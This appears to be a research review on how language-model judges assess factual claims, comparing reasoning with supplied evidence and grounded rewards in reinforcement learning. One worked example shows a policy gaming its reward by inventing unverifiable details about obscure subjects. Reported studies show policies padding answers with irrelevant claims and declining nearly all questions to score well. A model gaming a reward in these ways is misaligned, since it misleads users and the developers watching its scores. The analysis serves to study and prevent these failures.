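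Next, the researchers would test the judge on each fact with WikiProfile's encoding and recall tests. This gives three groups: facts the judge has not stored, facts it has stored but can't recall without thinking, and facts it recalls easily. The verdicts with and without thinking have to come from fresh runs, because some facts will land in the second group only because the judge failed the recall test by chance. Those facts would seem to improve on any second attempt, even without thinking.

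The judge would then assess every claim with the same weights and instructions, once giving only a verdict and once thinking first. A third condition with a short explanation, like Zhang and colleagues' non-thinking mode, would show how their results relate to a verdict given alone. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length would separate the effect of extra computation from the effect of the reasoning's content. As a check, the judge would also assess claims about arbitrary facts newer than its training data. Balanced accuracy on these should be 50% in every mode, and a higher figure would mean that the judge could infer the answers from the wording.

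The test would also have to be larger than the existing ones. For a comparison on the same n items, the standard error of the gain is about

√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

If the two modes differ in correctness on 10% of the items, a test with 306 pairs, like the knowledge part of *LegalRewardBench*, measures the gain with a standard error of about 1.8 points, or a 95% margin of about 3.5 points either way. A single judge's gain of one or two points on that test could easily be chance. At the same 10% rate, researchers would need roughly 2,000 items in each of the three groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points.

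Evaluations should report false acceptances and false rejections for each group of facts, because the two rates help separate the possible explanations. If thinking improves recall, both rates should fall for facts that the judge has stored but can't recall easily. If it only makes unfamiliar claims sound plausible, the judge will accept more claims, both true and false, about facts it has not stored. More errors on facts it recalls easily would mean that thinking is changing correct verdicts to wrong ones, as it did for Qwen3 on the vibration question.

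## What changes when the judge is given evidence

If judges get facts wrong because they lack knowledge, giving them the facts should help much more than further reasoning. Most experiments support this, but in the most striking one the evidence nearly revealed the answer, and in another a judge did worse with Google than with its own memory. Evidence also changes what a policy learns from the judge's scores.

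### Political claims with and without evidence

PolitiFact is an American fact-checking organisation whose journalists rate political claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, 2025) asked 15 models to predict these ratings for more than 6,000 claims. In the ungrounded condition, a model saw only the claim and who had made it. In the curated condition, it also received the best-matching summaries from a database of about 24,000 PolitiFact articles.

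The researchers measured agreement with PolitiFact by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings. F1 combines how often the model is right when it assigns a rating with the share of claims with that rating that it correctly identifies. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | No evidence | Six curated summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.27 | 0.90 |
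| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.38 |

Without evidence, three of the four reasoning models did better than their ordinary counterparts, and one did slightly worse. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a summary for general readers from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, gives the average gain from reasoning as 0.06, but this counts only the three models that improved. Including the fourth lowers the average to 0.04. When the models were given the summaries as evidence, o3-mini's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90, and the reasoning models scored within about 0.01 of their ordinary counterparts.

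Web search gave uneven results. The search version of GPT-4o scored 0.76, but Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 0.32 to 0.27 when it could search. Only 14 of Gemini's 6,137 answers contained a link, so it probably made little use of search.

The curated summaries nearly gave the models the answer. Each one ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the six summaries included the one for the right article for 98% of the claims. A model therefore had to find the matching summary and copy its rating, though Llama 3.2 3B often failed even at this. Web search could also uncover the verdict, since GPT-4o's search version linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its answers.

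The scores without evidence are also low because the model has to match PolitiFact's fine distinctions between ratings. A model could know everything relevant to a claim and still choose "False" where PolitiFact chose "Mostly False". DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-3 reached nearly 70% accuracy once researchers reduced the ratings to true and false. The summaries supplied PolitiFact's way of drawing these distinctions along with the facts, so the missing facts account for only part of the rise from 0.27 to 0.90.

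DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are held back by limited access to information, not by how they reason about it. Their experiment can't fully separate the two, because the summaries they gave the models included the verdicts, and copying a verdict takes hardly any reasoning. Removing the verdicts would make the test fairer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* came closer to this by giving judges the relevant knowledge without the answer, and balanced accuracy still rose by about 20 points.

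A question-answering test supports the same conclusion. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) uses questions generated from 2024 and 2025 Wikipedia articles, so many of the facts were too recent for the models to have learned. The table shows the percentage of single-step questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | No documents | Retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.1 | 80.6 |
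| GPT-5 mini (reasoning) | 12.9 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.3 | 82.5 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 39.4 | 83.5 |

Giving the judges documents raised their scores by 44 to 70 points. The reasoning models led by 2 and 11 points without documents, and by one point or less with them.

Reasoning may still help when the search goes wrong. When the retriever missed some of the pages a question required, GPT-4.1 gave a wrong answer 31% of the time and GPT-5 18%. The models differ in more than reasoning, but reasoning might also help a judge detect that a page is about the wrong person.

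### A judge that did better from memory

The main contrary result comes from RewardAgent, a system for scoring answers introduced in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025). It combines a scalar reward model called ArmoRM with a language model that checks facts and another check for whether an answer follows instructions. RewardAgent first selects the checks a prompt needs, then adds up the scores with equal weight.

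The factual check compares two answers in four steps. If one answer says that Toyota came to the United States in 1957 and the other says 1958, the language model would:

1. identify the year as the main difference between the answers;
2. write a query that would settle it, such as "When did Toyota enter the US market?";
3. gather evidence, either from Google or by answering the query from its own memory;
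4. score both answers for accuracy in the light of that evidence.

Checking only the differences between responses takes far fewer searches than checking every claim. When the judge recalls the evidence from memory, the procedure has no outside grounding and amounts to a chain of thought with a fixed plan.

The table shows the percentage of pairs judged correctly on the knowledge part of JudgeBench and the chat part of RM-Bench. RM-Bench also has pairs with factual errors, and it comes in a normal and a hard version. Guessing scores about 50%.

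| Judge | JudgeBench knowledge | RM-Bench normal | RM-Bench hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM alone | 51.9 | 76.7 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 51.9 | 60.5 | 15.0 |
| RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini, memory | 68.2 | 86.0 | 60.2 |
| RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini, Google | 60.7 | 84.2 | 59.7 |
| RewardAgent with Llama 3 8B, memory | 52.9 | 79.3 | 53.5 |
| RewardAgent with Llama 3 8B, Google | 55.2 | 76.0 | 49.9 |

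With GPT-4o mini, accuracy on JudgeBench was 7.5 points higher when the evidence came from memory than when it came from Google. The four-step plan itself evidently helped, because accuracy fell from 68.2% to 52.9% when the researchers replaced it with a single request for a score. The 15.3-point difference is one of the larger gains from written steps on knowledge questions, though some of it may come from better calculation on JudgeBench's exam questions.

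Peng and colleagues suggest that the search results contained irrelevant or misleading material, which is plausible because judges given an incorrect reference answer do worse than judges given none. As a rough illustration, suppose that judges always reach the right verdict with good evidence and guess at random with bad evidence. The scores would then mean that memory supplied good evidence for 36% of the JudgeBench pairs and Google for 21%.

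Another possibility is that the questions are about well-known material. Textbooks cover most of the material on university exams, so GPT-4o mini may already have learned many of the facts, and a few search excerpts would be a poor substitute for that knowledge. If an exam question comes with its own figures, probably no web page contains the answer. Vazhentsev and colleagues' results show a similar split. When Llama wrote out its verdicts, search results helped it only on the claims that human fact-checkers had assessed.

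If well-known facts were the whole explanation, a weaker model should gain more from Google, because it has stored fewer facts. The Llama version gained 2.3 points from Google on JudgeBench, but it lost more than 3 points on both versions of RM-Bench. Peng and colleagues did not examine which searches failed, so we can't tell from these results how much each explanation contributes.

The gap on JudgeBench, 11 or 12 of the 154 pairs, could also be partly chance. If the two versions of RewardAgent differed in correctness on 30% of the pairs, the margin of error would be about 8.6 points either way. The result is better evidence that search doesn't automatically improve a judge than that memory is the better source.

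### Training on claims the judge cannot check

In training, a policy can learn to make the kinds of claim that the judge gets wrong. Suppose a judge passes 10% of false claims about facts it has learned and 80% of false claims about facts it hasn't, and the policy earns one point for each claim that passes. (The figures in this example are invented.) On average, a false claim about a famous chemist's birthplace then earns 0.1 points, and one about a minor chemist's birthplace earns 0.8.

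Inventing a detail about an obscure chemist can even earn more points than an honest attempt at a famous one. Suppose the policy is right about famous chemists 60% of the time, and the judge passes 90% of true claims about them and 10% of false ones. An honest attempt then earns 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 points on average, compared with 0.8 for inventing a detail about an obscure chemist.

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best policy under these rewards satisfies

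new odds = old odds × exp(difference in average reward / β)

where the odds compare how often the policy makes one kind of claim rather than another. If the two kinds of falsehood start out equally common and β is 0.35, the obscure kind becomes exp(0.7/0.35), or about 7.4 times, as common as the checkable kind. The average reward for a false claim rises from 0.45 to 0.72, although every one of these claims is still false. A developer who watched only the scores would see an improvement.

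In the earlier accuracy formula, this lowers k, the share of claims whose facts the judge has stored. A judge's accuracy on a fixed benchmark therefore doesn't reliably predict its accuracy late in training, when the policy has moved towards subjects the judge knows less about. Thinking would slow this drift if it mainly improved the judge's recall, but speed it up if it mainly made the judge more lenient.

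No experiment described here directly measured this drift towards obscure falsehoods. The closest evidence comes from policies trained with different rewards. Peng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs of its own answers, using either ArmoRM or RewardAgent with Llama to choose the better one. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 54.8% to 51.6% with ArmoRM but rose to 55.3% with RewardAgent, which draws on memory by default. A structured check without outside evidence seems to have prevented a loss of accuracy, though it hardly improved it.

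### Rewards that check answers against documents

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compares three rewards for training Qwen3 models. The first is a rating from 0 to 10 of an answer's overall quality, given by a plain language-model judge. The second is VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims, retrieves documents for each claim and calculates the share of claims that the documents support. The third is the paper's own binary reward, which is 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between the answer and retrieved documents, and 0 if it finds any.

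The table shows hallucination rates as percentages. For long answers, the rate is the share of claims that are incorrect. For short answers, it is the share of questions the model answers incorrectly when it is allowed to say "I don't know".

| Reward used in training | 8B, long answers | 8B, short answers | 4B, long answers | 4B, short answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.9 | 60.6 | 66.2 | 68.7 |
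| Plain language-model judge | 65.4 | 58.4 | 68.1 | 67.2 |
| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 62.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5 | 27.6 | 37.7 | 41.9 |

Training with the plain judge made long answers slightly less accurate, while training with either grounded reward made them much more accurate. However, the plain judge rated general quality, so lack of knowledge is only one possible reason for its failure. It may have detected some errors but given them little weight. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by just 0.1. A cleaner comparison would instruct the same judge to look for factual errors both with and without documents.

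The policies learned mainly to leave out what they were unsure of, so the documents improved their scores without teaching them new facts. In biographies, the 8B model with the binary reward went from 30.0 claims per answer to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so wrong claims fell from about 21 to 5. On PopQA, the trained model declined 55% of the questions. When the researchers made it answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training.

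The binary reward has a gap similar to the ungrounded judge's. An invented detail passes if none of the retrieved documents contradicts it, and few would contradict one about a minor chemist's childhood. The researchers collected up to ten web pages for each prompt before training, so the policy could in principle learn to write about things those pages don't mention. In their final test, they counted unsupported claims as errors, and the error rate still fell sharply, so this gap did not cancel out the gains.

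VeriScore has the opposite weakness, because it counts a true claim against the policy if the search finds no support for it. It also gives partial credit, which encourages vague, safe statements. The 8B model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, dropped from 54.7% to 42.2% after training with VeriScore but only to 53.9% with the binary reward.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, dealt with this by adding terms to the reward. Their policy, Llama 3.1 8B, writes a chain of thought before its answer, and its reward is

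reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

Here T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that a search supports. B is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the untrained model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality, with λ and μ as weights. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

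The third term is included because of answers like one from an early experiment, in which the model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

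| Reward | Hallucination rate | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 30.3% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 25.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 31.9% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The reward for accuracy and detail gave the lowest hallucination rate, but also the answers that did worst when GPT-4o judged them. Replacing detail with relevance in the reward lowered accuracy somewhat but made the answers more useful than the untrained model's. A judge needs a source to check a claim about Wildes, but any competent judge can tell without one that a lecture on immigration law doesn't answer the question, so a judge with evidence is better used for accuracy and one without it for relevance.

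### What grounded rewards get wrong

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods for making models more factual, including the one from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, but could not fully reproduce any of them. When they applied all five to Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on the same questions, none substantially improved on the untrained model.

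This is weak evidence that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method fails. Amatya and colleagues' rerun used 400 training steps, about a tenth of the original number, and adjusted only a small set of added weights. The share of correct claims in biographies rose by 1.1 points, compared with 21.2 in the original paper. Amatya and colleagues accept that they can't conclude from this run what the full method can do. They also did not test the binary reward.

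Their analysis of the rewards doesn't depend on the length of training. They found that the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims in an answer, because the relevance term is too weak to offset the accuracy term. A policy could therefore raise its score by adding such claims. It is less clear whether the rerun policy learned to do so. Irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of its biographies, at the low end of the 36–46% range for all the methods that wrote long answers.

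Other rewards favoured length, format or brevity. The FAITH method trained on short answers to trivia questions, and the average length of its biographies fell from 274 words to 3. FAITH had the highest share of correct claims of all the methods on biographies, but its answers contained only 0.4 supported claims on average.

A method called KnowRL shows how a reward can favour silence. It gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the policy has a probability p of being right, an attempt earns on average

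2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

so declining pays better whenever p is below two thirds. When Amatya and colleagues used the settings in the released code, the policy ended up declining almost every question. It did not do so with the training stages and settings that the paper describes.

KnowRL's released model nevertheless declined 93% of 500 SimpleQA questions. Its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but this measure leaves out declined questions, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. Declining may be right when a policy doesn't know the answer, as with the binary reward, but accuracy measured this way can rise even when the policy answers very few questions.

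Grounded checks also make factual mistakes. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims that VeriScore had assessed. Where they agreed with each other, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Its errors are mostly wrongful rejections, whereas many ungrounded judges accept too many claims.

The choice of source also makes a large difference. When the researchers checked biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for the methods that wrote long answers. A policy rewarded for supported claims may learn to repeat what the source covers and avoid true details that are harder to find.

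### Agreement with a source and truth

Even a perfect comparison with a document shows only that the answer agrees with it, not that the answer is correct. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with the question of when George Orwell wrote *1984*. The document correctly gives 1949 as the year the novel was published, and the answer gives 1949 as the year Orwell wrote it, but he finished it in 1948. Reasoning helps the judge use the evidence here, because a judge that looks for matching names and dates will pass the answer, while one that reads more carefully will notice that publication and writing are different events.

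Reasoning is less likely to help when the document is wrong. The table gives a hypothetical example in which two sources disagree on the Toyota question, where the reference year is 1957.

| Answer | Year in the source | Agrees with the source | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 1957 | yes | yes |
| 1957 | 1958 | no | yes |
| 1958 | 1958 | yes | no |
| 1958 | 1957 | no | no |

A reward based only on agreement with the source would penalise the second answer and reward the third. To avoid both mistakes, the judge has to detect that the source is wrong, using either another source or knowledge stored in its weights.

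Ma and colleagues trained a reward model to judge agreement with the supplied documents separately from truth. For each sentence of an answer, the model first judges whether the sentence agrees with the documents. It then writes brief reasoning about what this implies, drawing on its own knowledge, and finally judges whether the sentence is true. People labelled both agreement and truth for about 93,000 sentences from answers to queries on Tencent's search engine, and could consult other sources. They also wrote the reasoning that the model learned to imitate.

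Because only 12% of the test sentences were false, the researchers measured F1 for finding those.

| Reward model | F1 on false sentences |
|---|---|
| One score for the whole answer | 0.256 |
| Truth of each sentence | 0.319 |
| Agreement, then truth | 0.324 |
| Agreement, reasoning, then truth | 0.338 |
| The same, with further reinforcement learning | 0.345 |

Flagging every sentence as false would score about 0.22, so even the best model is unreliable at finding false sentences. Written reasoning added only 0.015 to the score of a judge that already had documents. The largest improvement came from judging sentences separately.

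Ma and colleagues also used the reward model to train a policy, and GPT-4.1 graded the results. On 94 difficult queries, for which the researchers had already found at least one incorrect answer, the number of answers without any false sentence rose from 48 to 50 with this reward alone, to 53 with a reward for usefulness alone, and to 59 with both. On 100 easier queries, it rose from 66 to 84, 76 and 86, respectively. The test sets are small, and the gain of two answers on the difficult queries could easily be chance. On those queries, the supplied documents and the reward model's own knowledge did little by themselves to make the policy more accurate.
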